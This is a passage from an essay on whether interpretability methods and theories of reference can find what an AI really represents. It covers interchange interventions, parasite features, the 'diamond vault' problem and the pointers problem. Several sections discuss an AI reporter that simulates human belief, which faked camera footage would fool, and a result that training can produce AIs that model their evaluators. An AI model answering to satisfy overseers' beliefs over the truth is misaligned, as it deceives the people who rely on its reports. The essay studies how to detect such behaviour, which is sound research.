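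In experiments, the same thing happened even when the network could not do the task. One task was to complete sentences. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the right completion is "Juana". Using a flexible map, Sutter and colleagues matched a simple algorithm for this task to language models with random weights, with 100% interchange accuracy. They also matched it to small trained models that had never learned the task. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only about 3,000 steps into training, but the most flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start. With rotations, scores rose roughly as the model's own ability improved.

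Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice a dilemma. Networks may store some information in ways that rotations can't reveal, so researchers who use a narrow map can miss real variables, while those who use a flexible one can find variables that aren't there. There is no accepted principle for deciding how flexible the map should be.

One of their experiments suggests a partial remedy. They fitted the map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names. Its accuracy was low because it had been fitted to the particular examples and captured nothing general about the network.

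Geiger and colleagues build their reply on this kind of failure. They accept the theorem, and they grant that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map lets someone control the network's output as the algorithm describes. But they deny that this always explains the network's behaviour. People want an explanation that predicts what a system will do with inputs they haven't tried. Suppose a child can tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation because she compares the pictures in each pair and then compares the results. She should also succeed with arrows, if she can tell them apart. A map that works only on the examples used to fit it doesn't support such predictions. Geiger and colleagues expect better predictions from variables that are native to how the system works, which is one reason to prefer simple maps.

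This answers the worry about random networks better than it answers the worry about the vault. Developers can check a price-judging variable on new prices because they know the right answers. In the vault, the new cases that matter most are thefts nobody can detect. A variable for human belief would also generalise well to new scenes, so good generalisation doesn't show that a reporter uses the right variable.

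Another response is to fix the map in advance instead of learning it. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) does this by building a simpler network out of activations kept from the original. This removes the risk that the map itself performs the computation, but it also rules out finding variables that only a learned map would reveal.

### Variables that the network never uses

Even simple maps can mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, searched a language model for a rule that English doesn't have, under which "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". There was no reason to expect the model to follow this rule, yet swapping the supposed variable's value changed the verb as the rule required.

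The search had found an alignment map that combined two unrelated directions in the model's activity. Activity along one direction differed between sentences about men and sentences about women, while moving along the other made a plural verb more likely. Copying a value from a sentence about a woman therefore also pushed the model towards "are". The researchers call this a parasite feature and prove that a reversible linear map can always produce one if the two directions exist and separate the cases widely enough.

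The researchers found a more worrying example in arithmetic, where the proposed variable was plausible. A person adding 27 and 64 carries a one to the tens and gets 91, but doesn't need to carry when adding 18 and 11. If Llama 3.1-8B, another language model, has a variable for carrying, then copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the model's answer from 91 to 81. The researchers found a pair of directions that had this effect. But when they deleted both directions from the model's activity, its accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The model had apparently been adding without these directions, though networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

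Their maps were slightly more flexible than the rotations that Wu and colleagues used, and rotations alone did not reliably produce these false variables, so the result doesn't overturn the Alpaca study. But it shows that high interchange accuracy is not enough, and that researchers should also delete a proposed variable and see whether ordinary performance drops.

### How language models keep belief and fact apart

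For the vault, researchers need to know whether a network represents what people believe separately from what is true. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They gave a language model short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then asked it what one character believes a container holds.

They proposed that the model works in steps. It first marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its type in the story. When it reaches the question, it uses the marks for the character and the container to find the mark of the matching drink, then uses that mark to fetch the drink's name. They call each of these two retrievals a lookback. When a story mentions that one character can see the other, another lookback adds what the observer has learned.

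An interchange intervention supported the middle of this process. In one story the right answer was "coffee", the second drink mentioned. In a second story, with new drinks and the order reversed, it was "tea", the first drink mentioned. The researchers copied activity from the second story into the first, at the last token before the answer. When they copied from late layers, the model answered "tea", so those layers already held the drink's name. When they copied from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which was the right answer to neither question but was the first drink mentioned in the first story. The copied activity must therefore have meant something like "the first drink". They saw the effect consistently across 80 pairs of stories.

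Each character in these stories fills a different container, so a character may not know what a container holds but never has a false belief about it. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used conflicts more like the one in the vault. They gave their models text saying that Anna believes a cup is blue and that it is really red, then asked about Anna's belief or about the cup.

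The researchers found that the models did not keep the two colours in separate places for belief and fact. A part of the network that controlled the answer about Anna's belief controlled the answer about the real cup about 90% as effectively. Another part, active at the end of the question, worked like a switch that selected Anna's colour, and a separate switch selected the real colour. When the researchers copied the first switch from a text about somebody's belief, the model changed its answer from the real colour to Anna's colour, and never gave the colour from the other text.

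Steele and colleagues also ran the deletion check. In one model, deleting the belief switch reduced correct answers about belief from 96% to 0%, and deleting the reality switch reduced correct answers about reality from 100% to 2%. Deleting a random part of the same size made almost no difference. These models therefore rely on the switches in normal use, whereas Llama does not rely on its supposed carrying variable.

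If a vault AI worked this way, developers who looked for one variable for the diamond and another for human belief might find a single store that serves both. A reporter would be a direct translator or a human simulator depending on which switch it used. But the text given to these models stated what was real, and they had to keep track of which statement that was, whereas the vault AI has to infer that the footage is false.

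### Diamond, camera and belief

Suppose, to keep the formalism simple, that the vault AI does have separate variables, each with the value 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no":

- *D*: the diamond is in the vault.
- *T*: someone has tampered with the camera so that it always shows a diamond.
- *C*: the camera shows a diamond.
- *H*: a human observer believes that the diamond is there.

The rules are that *C* = 1 if *D* = 1 or *T* = 1, and that *H* = *C*. A direct translator answers with *D* and a human simulator with *H*. A third reporter, which describes the footage, answers with *C*.

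Take a base scene in which the diamond sits safely on its pedestal, and a source scene in which a thief removes it in full view. Nobody tampers with the camera in either. The three reporters give the same answers in both scenes, but swaps between the scenes can tell them apart:

| Copied from the theft into the safe scene | Direct translator | Footage describer | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
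| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *D*, with its usual effects on *C* and *H* | No | No | No |
| *C* | Yes | No | No |
| *H* | Yes | Yes | No |
| *D*, while *C* and *H* keep their old values | No | Yes | Yes |

The test in the last row recreates, inside the AI, a theft hidden by false footage. Developers can run it without an example of a successful deception, because people can label both of the original scenes correctly.

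This matters because training on correct answers alone can't guarantee honesty. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluators make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between equally capable AIs may produce one that simulates the evaluators. If the evaluators do make mistakes in training, and the AI can learn to predict them, every AI that is fully capable by the training standard will simulate the evaluators. The first result covers methods that depend only on an AI's behaviour. It doesn't rule out interchange interventions, which act on the AI's internal states, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using such tools to give feedback.

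But the test is only as reliable as the search for *D*. A parasite feature could make a human simulator look honest. The AI's activity might contain one direction that differs between scenes with and without the diamond, and another that changes the reporter's answer. If the alignment map combined them into a single "diamond variable", swapping that variable would turn "yes" into "no", as though the reporter's answer depended on the diamond. Developers could check for this by deleting the variable and asking the reporter ordinary questions. They would have to delete it only from the information that reaches the reporter, because deleting it from the predictor would also change the predicted footage and therefore the human simulator's answers.

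### A variable's role and a word's history

Even a perfect search would not settle what "diamond" means. The equations contain the letters *D*, *C* and *H*, and the person who wrote the list supplied the English descriptions beside them. Causal abstraction takes this human-level model as given and tests whether the network matches it. Even if all three variables match perfectly, the scores don't show which one people are asking about when they ask whether the diamond is in the vault.

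A badly chosen human-level model can even lead us to pick *H* when *D* is correct. If a developer defines "diamond" as a variable that makes observers say "diamond", swaps of *H* will match the model more often than swaps of *D*, just as human belief predicts faulty labels better than the diamond's presence does.

The scores also wouldn't rule out an over-broad variable such as "diamond or glass copy", unless the human-level model included a test that glass would fail. The formalism doesn't favor human categories either. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that any circuit in a network counts as an interpretation of itself, though not a useful one.

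Geiger and colleagues set three conditions for a variable inside a system to represent a property. The variable must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the variable to misrepresent the property. In their example of the child who compares pictures, a variable represents "these two faces have the same expression" because of what affects it and what it affects. But they assume from the start that the system's inputs and outputs have meanings. In the vault, a reporter's outputs are answers to questions about "diamond", so this assumption takes for granted what a translator needs to find out.

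A word's role in the network can't be enough to determine what it refers to. Every swap has the same effect in the identical networks on Earth and Twin Earth, so any program that matches one matches the other equally well. But "water" refers to a different liquid on each planet because the word has a different history there.

History has the opposite weakness, since it can identify the kind of stone people named without showing where an AI represents that kind. The two approaches could therefore divide the work:

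1. Use the history of the word, together with a modest description, to choose the referent, which for "diamond" is the inner constitution of the named stones.
2. Write a human-level model with that constitution as one variable. Include effects that reach the AI as data, such as photographs, the readings of a scratching machine and what jewellers said.
3. Search the AI for matching variables, using the simplest maps that work. Fit the maps on some stones, jewellers and instruments, test them on others, and delete each variable to see whether the AI's predictions get worse.
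4. Check that the reporter's answer changes when the constitution changes while the footage and people's beliefs stay the same.

Suppose that, in the AI's model of the past, a jeweller mistakes a piece of glass for a diamond and calls it one, and a machine then scratches it. Researchers could copy in the constitution of a real diamond without changing the stone's appearance. The machine should then fail to scratch the stone, but the jeweller should still call it a diamond. If they instead copied in the belief of a jeweller who had recognised a fake, the jeweller's remark should change, but the machine should still scratch the stone. These two swaps distinguish the constitution from the belief by their effects. The history of the word "diamond" then determines that it names the constitution.

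This combination is more promising than either part alone, but it still depends on people to write a suitable human-level model. The third step also becomes less reliable the less the AI thinks like us. Geiger and colleagues know of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable in a way that linear maps can't capture. That is encouraging, but most researchers have searched with linear maps, and language models learn from human writing, so their categories may be unusually close to ours. If an AI thought in terms nobody recognises, researchers might need a very complicated map from its variables to "diamond". With a map that complicated, they could also find a diamond variable in a network with random weights.

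## Whether human concepts are variables in human models

Suppose an AI has to learn what a woman cares about, so it shows her pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In one world, a genocide is happening in a remote country. None of the pictures shows it, so she ranks that world the same as a similar one without a genocide. In a few other worlds, the pictures include news photographs of mass graves, and she ranks those worlds low. The AI may conclude that she wants to keep mass graves out of the news.

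*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) opens with this example. The woman cares about the killing itself, not about her estimate of how much killing there is. But "genocide" is a latent variable in her model of the world, a quantity she infers rather than observes directly. Trees, cars and other people's happiness are also latent variables, since only light reaches her eyes. Wentworth argues that human values depend on such variables. He starts with the variables in a person's head and asks what, if anything, they correspond to outside it, whereas causal-historical theorists start with past uses of a word and look for what caused them.

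### Variables that may match nothing

Wentworth represents a human as an ideal reasoner who chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

E[*u*(*X*) | do(*A* = *a*)].

Here *X* stands for all the variables in her model, *u* measures how good their values are, and "do" marks the action as an intervention. E is an average over everything she thinks might be the case, so the whole expression is her estimate. The AI in the example pursues worlds that score well on such an estimate. Calling that a mistake assumes that *u*(*X*) has a real value that her estimate can miss. But *X* is defined only inside her model. Wentworth therefore calls talk of her values being satisfied in the world itself a "type error", a programmer's term for applying an operation to the wrong sort of thing.

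The variables in a person's model seem to her to point to real things. The pointers problem is to say which things those are, whether in the physical world or in another model such as an AI's, and what it means for a variable to correspond to one. A variable may match nothing, as with ghosts or perpetual motion machines. She may never compute a variable's value, as when she cares about the happiness of strangers she will never think of, because her model fills in details only when she needs them to answer a question. Her evidence may also never determine the value. She might pay to have her name engraved on a plaque aboard a spacecraft leaving the solar system, and she would mind if the engraver left it off, even though she would never find out.

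An AI can't recover the variables just by watching her choices. For any *u*, define a new function of her observations *o* and her actions *a*:

*v*(*o*, *a*) = E[*u*(*X*) | *o*, do(*A* = *a*)].

Someone who cared only about *v* would make the same choices in every situation as someone who cared about genocide. We therefore could not tell from a complete record of her behaviour whether she cares about genocide or about signs of it.

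If the AI uses her model, it will predict the world badly, but if it uses its own, the variables she cares about may not be there. Wentworth thinks some of those variables would be in both models, because even a very alien mind would notice that examining one tree yields information about others, so it would have a use for something like "tree".

### Objections from readers

Some readers doubted the starting point. One suggested that we want a friend to be happy, not just to seem happy, because a pretence would eventually fail and hurt us. The plaque is a good counterexample, since no one will ever discover that omission.

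Another reader told Wentworth that an advanced AI will understand English, so people can pick out its variables by using words. He replied that the AI may contain the right variable without people knowing which one it is. Suppose developers train an AI to make someone press a button as often as possible, and she promises to press it in return for a fusion generator. The AI may understand exactly what she wants and still give her a design with side effects that she will notice only after pressing. The reader answered that this AI has the wrong motive, which is a separate problem from finding the variable.

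The reader was right to separate the two, and language models have since made the objection stronger. A later commenter observed that a robot running on a language model can pass the butter when asked. But people can see whether they got the butter, so a human simulator would do just as well on a request like that.

Readers also found the ghost example harmless, because if somebody wants ghosts to be happy and there are none, the AI has nothing to do. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Demski, 2021) gives a harder version, in which a community justifies honesty, hard work and not murdering relatives as ways to please the ghosts of its ancestors. If its members learned that there are no ghosts, they could keep the rules without the justification, abandon the rules too, or keep only those they would have adopted anyway. They might not trust their own first reaction, so an AI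 would not help them by merely predicting that reaction.

A reviewer of Wentworth's post objected that people learn, so they don't have one fixed model. The reviewer proposed modeling a person as having a loose basic model and many detailed theories that refine it. Each theory comes with a map ι from its states to the basic ones, and the value of a detailed state *s* is *r*(ι(*s*)), where *r* assigns values to basic states. A person who wants the cat indoors can then consider any theory of physics that can be translated into terms of cats and houses. This explains how people can keep their values when they adopt new theories, provided the basic model is loose enough for the truth to fit it.

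### Two models and two maps

In 2021, shortly before the report on eliciting latent knowledge, Christiano described translation as a relation between two models. The human's model has four parts:

- *S*, the histories of the world that the human can conceive of, such as solid objects moving around
- *P*, how probable the human thinks each history is
- Ω, the possible observations, such as videos
- *O*, a function that gives the video each history would produce

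The AI has its own *S*′, *P*′ and *O*′, but shares the videos. A function called Answer takes a question and a set of probabilities over *S* and returns an answer in ordinary language.

The intended map *c* takes each of the AI's histories to a human history that describes the same events. When someone asks a question *q* about a video ω, the intended answer is

Answer(*q*, *c*(*P*′(*s*′ | *O*′(*s*′) = ω))).

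In words, the AI works out what happened in its own terms, translates the result with *c*, and then answers. It could also use an indirect map, *c*\*, which goes through the video:

*c*\*(*s*′) = *P*(*s* | *O*(*s*) = *O*′(*s*′)).

This map, which is the human simulator written as a translation, takes one of the AI's histories, computes what the camera would show, and returns what a human would infer from the footage.

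In Christiano's example, a camera shows a cat in a room. Either the cat is there, or somebody has hacked the camera. Suppose the human considers a real cat 1,000 times as likely as a hacked camera:

| What happened, in the AI's model | Intended map | Indirect map |
|---|---|---|
| The cat is in the room | Real cat | Real cat, with probability 99.9% |
| Somebody hacked the camera | Hacked camera | Real cat, with probability 99.9% |

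The second error comes from translating through the video, which is the same in both cases. The human understands what a hacked camera is, so a missing concept isn't the cause.

Christiano hoped to rule out the indirect map by looking at how histories change. Let *t* be a small change, such as turning the camera to the left, and let *f* and *f*′ give its effects in the human's model and the AI's. A good map should satisfy

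*c*(*f*′(*t*, *s*′)) = *f*(*t*, *c*(*s*′)),

so that turning the camera and then translating gives the same result as translating and then turning it. Suppose the hacked camera plays a recording. Turning it doesn't change the video, so the indirect map still returns a real cat seen from the original angle. Translating first also returns a real cat, but turning the camera then changes the angle. The two results differ, so the indirect map fails. Unfortunately, developers would need to know *f*′, and Christiano saw no good way to learn it from the AI's model without relying on the indirect map.

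The intended map is also flawed, because it loses information. Suppose the AI models bacteria and the human has never heard of them. The map keeps the fact that Alice is sick but discards the bacteria, so the human can't predict the course of her illness. If the human had no concept of sickness either, her cough would seem random. The map must also choose between "sick" and "not sick" even if Alice has only a few unusual bacteria in her lungs that will never make her ill. Christiano thought it would be better in that case for the AI to explain the complication. He expected the loss of information to do little harm, because events that people can't understand matter only through effects that they can, but he worried about what this meant for asking whether humans are in control.

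Externalists object for a different reason. They hold that some words can be true in one case and false in another even when the human's model represents both cases identically. Suppose doctors who know nothing of bacteria use "plague" for the disease that struck their town. Two new patients have identical symptoms, but only one has the bacterium that caused the original cases. If "plague" refers to the disease underlying those cases, only that patient has it. But if the doctors' model contains only symptoms, the intended map sends both patients to the same human history, so Answer gives the same reply for both. The same happens whenever *c*(*s*′₁) = *c*(*s*′₂). Christiano mentioned that Answer could apply to the AI's histories directly, but assumed that going through the human's model would be simpler.

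### Four cases compared

The table compares what each view implies in four cases. The third column shows what follows if a word means a variable in the speaker's model and a translator finds its match by looking for whatever plays the same role in another model.

| Case | Externalist verdict | Latent-variable verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Twin Earth duplicates say "water" | They refer to different liquids | They have the same variable |
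| A fake diamond that passes every known test | Not a diamond | Not a diamond, if the human model allows for such fakes |
| "Ghost" | Refers to nothing | The variable matches nothing but still affects choices |
| "Depression", if it has no single underlying cause | Probably refers to what the diagnosed cases share | Nothing plays the role of the single cause |

The views are compatible in the case of the twins, who can have the same variable even if it stands for H2O in one head and XYZ in the other. The views conflict only if someone claims that comparing two models is enough to find the referent, and the case of the two identical networks shows that it isn't.

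Most people know that convincing fakes exist, so the views usually agree about them. The views disagree when a fake differs from the real thing in a way the human model cannot represent, as with the two plague patients.

Externalism and the latent-variable view address different questions about "ghost". Externalism explains why the answer to "Is there a ghost in the attic?" is "no", while the latent-variable view explains why the person who asked won't sleep there. Externalists still need some description to stop "ghost" from referring to the draughts and dreams behind ghost stories, just as they needed one to stop "phlogiston" from referring to oxygen.

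Demski points out that people talk about depression as a single hidden condition, while many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another, as when poor sleep lowers someone's mood and low mood disturbs sleep. An AI that modelled each of these links might have no variable for depression. According to Wentworth, the variables in a model that fits the world badly will not correspond to anything. Externalists can reply that people often refer to things they describe wrongly. In Kripke's example, speakers still refer to Gödel when they wrongly credit him with Schmidt's proof.

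The externalists are right about this case. A reporter that told a patient there was no such thing as depression would mislead her badly. Finding a variable's match by its role in a person's beliefs is a form of description theory, and it fails as other forms do, because the beliefs may be false. However, some hybrid theories would also leave "depression" without a referent, because they require a referent to have a single inner constitution.

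### When another mind must have a matching variable

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when such a match is certain to exist. Two reasoners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may use different latent variables to explain every connection between them. Alice can be sure that her variable Λ is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if Λ meets two conditions:

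- Mediation: for someone who knows Λ, *X*₁ provides no further information about *X*₂.
- Redundancy: *X*₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is *X*₂.

The temperature of a gas that has settled in a closed container nearly meets both conditions. Measuring any sizeable portion of the gas reveals the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one portion give almost no information about those in a distant one. Bob's variable must include the temperature because it has to account for everything the two portions have in common. The conditions are also necessary. Bob could use either *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his variable, so Alice must be able to work out Λ from either one.

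The theorem tolerates small errors. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results usually agree unless the coin is almost fair. After seeing one batch, the remaining uncertainty about the other batch's result is 0.058 bits on average. The coin's bias therefore determines the result to within about 0.12 bits.

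A diamond's crystal structure plausibly meets the conditions too, since people could identify it by scratching one part of the stone or by shining light through another. This is some reason to expect a matching variable in any AI that predicts the results of both tests as people do. But the theorem connects variables to other variables, not to things, so it can't be used to distinguish H2O from XYZ. Wentworth and Lorell also leave open which words name which variables.

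It is also unclear how many human concepts qualify. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) argues that work on natural latents relies on the same few examples, such as gases, dogs and trees, and rarely considers friendship or goodness. It proposes testing the theory on a wider list that includes oranges, one particular dog, monogamy and consciousness. A commenter doubts that even "chair" would pass, because stools, rocking chairs and airplane seats may have nothing in common except that one person can sit on them.

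### Variables that defer to the world

The two views fit together better if some human variables already leave room for discovery. A person's model might contain a rule like this:

*x* is diamond if and only if *x* has *K*, where *K* is whatever underlies most of these samples.

She doesn't know what *K* is, so her model has a blank that an AI with better physics can fill in. Archimedes seems to have had such a blank for gold, since he doubted the usual tests for it. If the doctors had one for "plague", their model would distinguish patients whose illness has the same hidden cause as the original cases from other patients, even though the doctors had never heard of bacteria. The intended map could then send the two patients to different human histories.

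Neptune shows how the world can determine what a variable stands for. As Friedl and colleagues recount, astronomers inferred the planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, so it was a latent variable for them until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. It was about one degree from where they had calculated. Their variable stood for whatever was disturbing Uranus, so it stood for Neptune despite the error in position.

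Demski gives a reason for people to let an AI fill in such blanks. Someone can have a variable for depression without thinking that her own judgements about it are the best available. She might trust a psychiatrist who had won a Nobel prize for a new theory of depression to judge better than she could how depressed someone was. She could likewise come to believe that an AI's estimates track depression more closely than hers. Demski stresses that the estimates should track depression itself, as she conceives of it, not her opinion of who is depressed, because an AI could match her opinion by fooling her. He prefers this standard to using the best available translation, which would produce an answer even when every translation was bad.

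This reconciliation concedes a lot to externalists. The phrase "these samples" picks out the samples that the speaker's community came across, without describing them, so Oscar and his twin could share a rule for "water" and still refer to different liquids. The latent-variable view adds an account of what in a person's head makes the community's history with those samples relevant.

Devitt objects to causal descriptivism on the grounds that speakers don't know the relation that fixes reference. His objection seems to apply here too, but a person can follow a rule without being able to state it. She follows the rule for "diamond" if she would stop calling a stone a diamond on learning that it had the wrong structure. An AI could check this by modelling how she would react to the news.

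Deference is most plausible for substances, species and infectious diseases, where people usually accept scientists' findings as corrections. It may be partial even in these cases, as the mixed survey answers about water on Twin Earth suggest. It is implausible for "chair", since hardly anyone expects scientists to discover that stools are not chairs. It gives the wrong result for "ghost", because the word would then refer to the draughts and dreams that underlie the reports. Depression falls in between, since people defer to psychiatrists about it but the cases may have no common nature.

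Sometimes even experts are unclear about whether a variable defers. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists account for this with a latent variable called Spearman's *g* (general intelligence). They might mean whatever underlies the scores, which brain research could then identify, or they might only be summarising the correlations. In *Disambiguating Latent Variables*, Hood (2016) argues that an equivocal understanding of *g* has led some researchers to paradoxical conclusions about cognitive ability, and discusses the Flynn effect, the long-term rise in average intelligence-test scores, as one case. An AI that had copied the psychologists' equations still couldn't tell which they meant, because the equations are the same either way.

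### Concepts without referents

Internalists can argue that a concept can explain behavior without referring to anything. A man's concept of a ghost explains why he avoids the churchyard at night, whether or not ghosts exist. One critic of the pointers problem went further and called the search for what concepts really refer to a leftover from bad metaphysics. On this view, a concept only has to connect with patterns in what people perceive. "Ghost" meets this requirement if ghosts are white, moan and fly, but "soul" does not. Two minds in the same world should then come to agree on how probable various sentences are, and the critic thought no firmer guarantee was possible.

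This would be enough for ordinary conversation, but it fails when the camera is hacked. The real cat and the recording produce the same perceptions, so a concept tied only to those perceptions applies equally to both. An AI that faked everything its users would ever see could make any such sentence true.

Internalists can do better by also using the structure of the human model. The camera-turning test rules out the indirect map because of how histories change, without relying on what "cat" refers to. If developers could run this test, they could explain what is wrong with a human simulator in terms an internalist accepts. Structure alone still can't determine whether "water" refers to H2O or XYZ. That matters when the samples people named and another substance play exactly the same role in their model, which happens less often than a camera being fooled.

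The internalists are also right that a questioner sometimes needs something other than a referent. An eighteenth-century altruist deciding whether to eat meat might ask whether animals have souls. If "soul" refers to nothing, a reporter that looked only for a referent would answer "no", and he would take that as permission. To avoid misleading him, the reporter needs information about the role the concept plays in his decision. It should answer that it can find nothing matching his idea of a soul in animals or in people, but that animals can suffer.

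## Pencils, money and the word good

The procedure for finding diamond works because the stones people named share a structure that explains how they behave. Many of the words in people's questions to an AI may not name things with a shared structure like this. Someone might ask whether the money is still in the vault, or whether a plan would be good for her town, and neither "money" nor "good" names a crystal or a chemical. A translator can trace both words back to the things people applied them to, but it then has to work out what those things have in common, which may not be a hidden structure.

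### Pencils that turn out to be alive

Putnam thought that his account of "water" also covered most other nouns, including words for artifacts. He borrowed a story from Rogers Albritton in which people discover that pencils have nerves inside and produce young that grow into full-sized pencils, and that nobody has ever manufactured one. Putnam thought we would then say that pencils are organisms, so "pencil" can't simply mean an artifact for writing with. He concluded that it refers to whatever has the same nature as the normal pencils around here. He made an exception for words such as "hunter", which just means someone who hunts. He also admitted that people who made the discovery might instead say that there are no pencils, because they think they already know roughly what it takes to be one.

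In 1978 Stephen Schwartz replied that pencils have no hidden nature to share. Bianchi, in *Kind terms and semantic uniformity*, quotes his view that superficial characteristics such as form and function make something a pencil. Someone who used the word for anything of the right shape that writes would call Albritton's creatures pencils too, so the story doesn't count against a descriptive account of the word. Olivero, in *Putnam on Artifactual Kind Terms*, instead objects that the story shows only that "pencil" could turn out to be a natural-kind word.

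Schwartz later gave a better argument, which Marconi (2013) develops in *Pencils Have a Point*. Suppose our pencils turn out to be alien spying devices that never wrote anything, and the aliens made us imagine the writing. We would still want something to write with, so we would put graphite into wooden sticks and call those pencils. People would go on using the old description even after learning that it was false of every sample. But if all cats turned out to be robots, nobody could yet respond by making a genuine cat.

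A translator that treated "pencil" like "diamond" would look for whatever explains the marks that most pencils leave. It would find a rod of graphite and clay, and then report that a box of coloured pencils, whose cores contain wax and pigment, had no pencils in it. Function is a better guide but isn't enough. Marconi points out that cups and mugs have the same function but different names, and that aspirin kept its name after its makers began producing it to prevent blood clots as well as to relieve pain. Psychologists haven't found a single criterion. Olivero cites experiments in which children and adults classified artifacts more by form than by function, and other work concluding that the classification depends on context and purpose.

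### Makers, users and a Martian with a doorstop

Hilary Kornblith took a position between Putnam's and Schwartz's. He accepted that artifacts differ from natural kinds, but argued that words for both refer in the same way. Someone can use "rheostat" to refer to rheostats without being able to say what one is. Kornblith imagined a Martian anthropologist who finds a doorstop and names the kind it belongs to "glug". He thought "glug" would refer to doorstops, even though the Martian had no idea what they were for.

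Marconi doubts this. The doorstop is a block of iron, so it is also a weight and a possible weapon. If the Martian next found a wooden wedge, he would have no reason to call it a glug. This is the qua problem again, and it is harder here than for diamond because the two doorstops share no inner structure. The Martian could stipulate that "glug" means whatever kind the makers took the object to be, but then the makers' ideas would determine what he referred to.

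Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, argues that makers' ideas do play this role. On her account, something belongs to an artifactual kind *K* only if:

- it results from a largely successful intention to make a *K*, and
- the maker's idea of a *K* largely matches that of some earlier makers, if there were any.

A potter who means to make a cup but leaves a gap in it has made a bad cup, but if the clay flies off the wheel, she hasn't made a cup. The word "largely" allows a kind to change over time, as bottles changed from glass milk bottles to plastic baby bottles. Makers can't all be badly wrong about what they are making, although everyone else can. An outsider can still use Kornblith's method and refer to "whatever kind of artifact these are", but only because the makers already had an idea of the kind.

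Olivero objects that people also find new uses for artifacts. Engineers designed vacuum tubes to amplify signals and later built them into microwave ovens, and Olivero thinks that Thomasson would have to deny that the ones in ovens are vacuum tubes. That doesn't seem to follow, since a later maker's idea only has to mostly match an earlier one. But the objection suggests that a translator should consider users as well as makers.

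Marconi gives users the larger role. He distinguishes an artifact's function from its point, which is the role it plays in people's lives. Reading glasses help the eye to focus on near objects, but much of their point is that modern people need to read. He imagines an alien anthropologist that doesn't eat through its mouth and so mistakes forks for ritual objects. It could correct the mistake only by studying people, because examining the forks wouldn't reveal it.

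Bianchi defends a single theory for all such nouns, partly because "pencil" and "tiger" behave alike grammatically. On his view, both words name kinds, and a kind can be any grouping that people found interesting enough to name, however superficial. This may be right as a theory of reference, but it doesn't help a translator much, because the hard part is finding out which grouping people named. To do that for artifacts, the AI needs to know what people make them for and how they use them. An AI trained on human writing is much better placed to do this than the Martian, as long as its developers let it use what it knows about human purposes.

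### What makes a banknote money

In the diamond vault example, developers tried to keep the reporter from answering with what people believe. They can't do the same for money, because coins, paper notes and cowry shells have no physical structure in common and count as money only because people treat them as money.

Thomasson builds on John Searle's account of institutions, in which people collectively accept rules of the form "*X* counts as *Y* in context *C*". In the United States, for example, bills issued by the Bureau of Engraving and Printing count as money. Her principle, applied to money, is:

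*x* is money ⇔ there is a set of conditions *C* such that people collectively accept that anything meeting *C* is money, and *x* meets *C*.

It follows that people can't be wrong to accept *C* as sufficient, because their accepting it makes it sufficient. This is the opposite of Putnam's view of gold, on which a whole community could be using the wrong test. People can still be wrong about why their rules hold. For example, they may think God appointed their king, when their own acceptance makes him king.

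People can also be wrong about a particular banknote. Suppose that the vault holds cash and someone asks whether the money is still there:

| What the vault holds | What people believe about it | Does it meet the accepted rule? | Is it money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine notes | That it is money | Yes | Yes |
| Forgeries that nobody has noticed | That it is money | No | No |
| Genuine notes that everyone takes for forgeries | That it is not money | Yes | Yes |
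| Cowry shells, after people have switched to gold | That it is not money | No | No |

A human simulator answers with what people believe about the contents of this vault, so it gets the forgeries wrong. A reporter that ignores beliefs gets the shells wrong, because they stopped being money when people switched to gold, though nothing about the shells themselves changed. The right variable combines the general rule people accept for what counts as money with the physical facts about whether these objects satisfy it. Developers who want to exclude human belief from the answers therefore have to specify which beliefs they mean.

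Marriage is a harder case, because the rule requires people to accept that this particular couple is marrying. But only the beliefs of the couple, the official and the witnesses count, so someone who watches the ceremony on camera can be wrong about whether it was real. Some accepted rules now refer to a computer's output. For example, a bank may treat borrowers as "high risk" whenever its credit-scoring AI labels them that way.

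### Social kinds that people misdescribe

People can follow a rule without knowing much about what it creates. Haslanger (2020) observes that a competent speaker may be unable to say what a sheriff is, since a full answer would include facts about a sheriff's jurisdiction and responsibilities. Some social kinds don't depend on beliefs about themselves. Thomasson's examples include recessions, which depend on what people think and do about money but could happen in a country where nobody had the idea of a recession. Economists can discover what a recession is much as chemists discovered what water is, although the AI's variable for recessions would have to include people's beliefs about money.

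Words for race and gender are more controversial. Haslanger (2005), in *What Are We Talking About?*, notes that theorists disagree over whether these words refer to natural kinds, social kinds or nothing. Philosophers usually consult native speakers' intuitions to settle what a word means. Haslanger argues that semantic externalism gives a reason to look further, because people may misdescribe what their words refer to. She distinguishes the concept people think they are using from the one that fits how they actually use the word. Many people think of race as a biological division. But if the people they classify together are united by how society treats them, the word may refer to that social grouping, just as "Gödel" refers to Gödel even when speakers believe something false about him.

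But the same facts would support treating "race" like "phlogiston". If being biological is an essential part of the description, nothing fits it and the word has no referent. Causal history alone can't decide between these verdicts, because they differ over how much of the description has to be true. Critics also object that arguments about gold and water don't show that ordinary intuitions are irrelevant to social kinds, which people's practices help create. Mallon points out that the externalist approach may in some cases lead to kinds made up of the material effects of past social practices, and he acknowledges that this has counterintuitive consequences.

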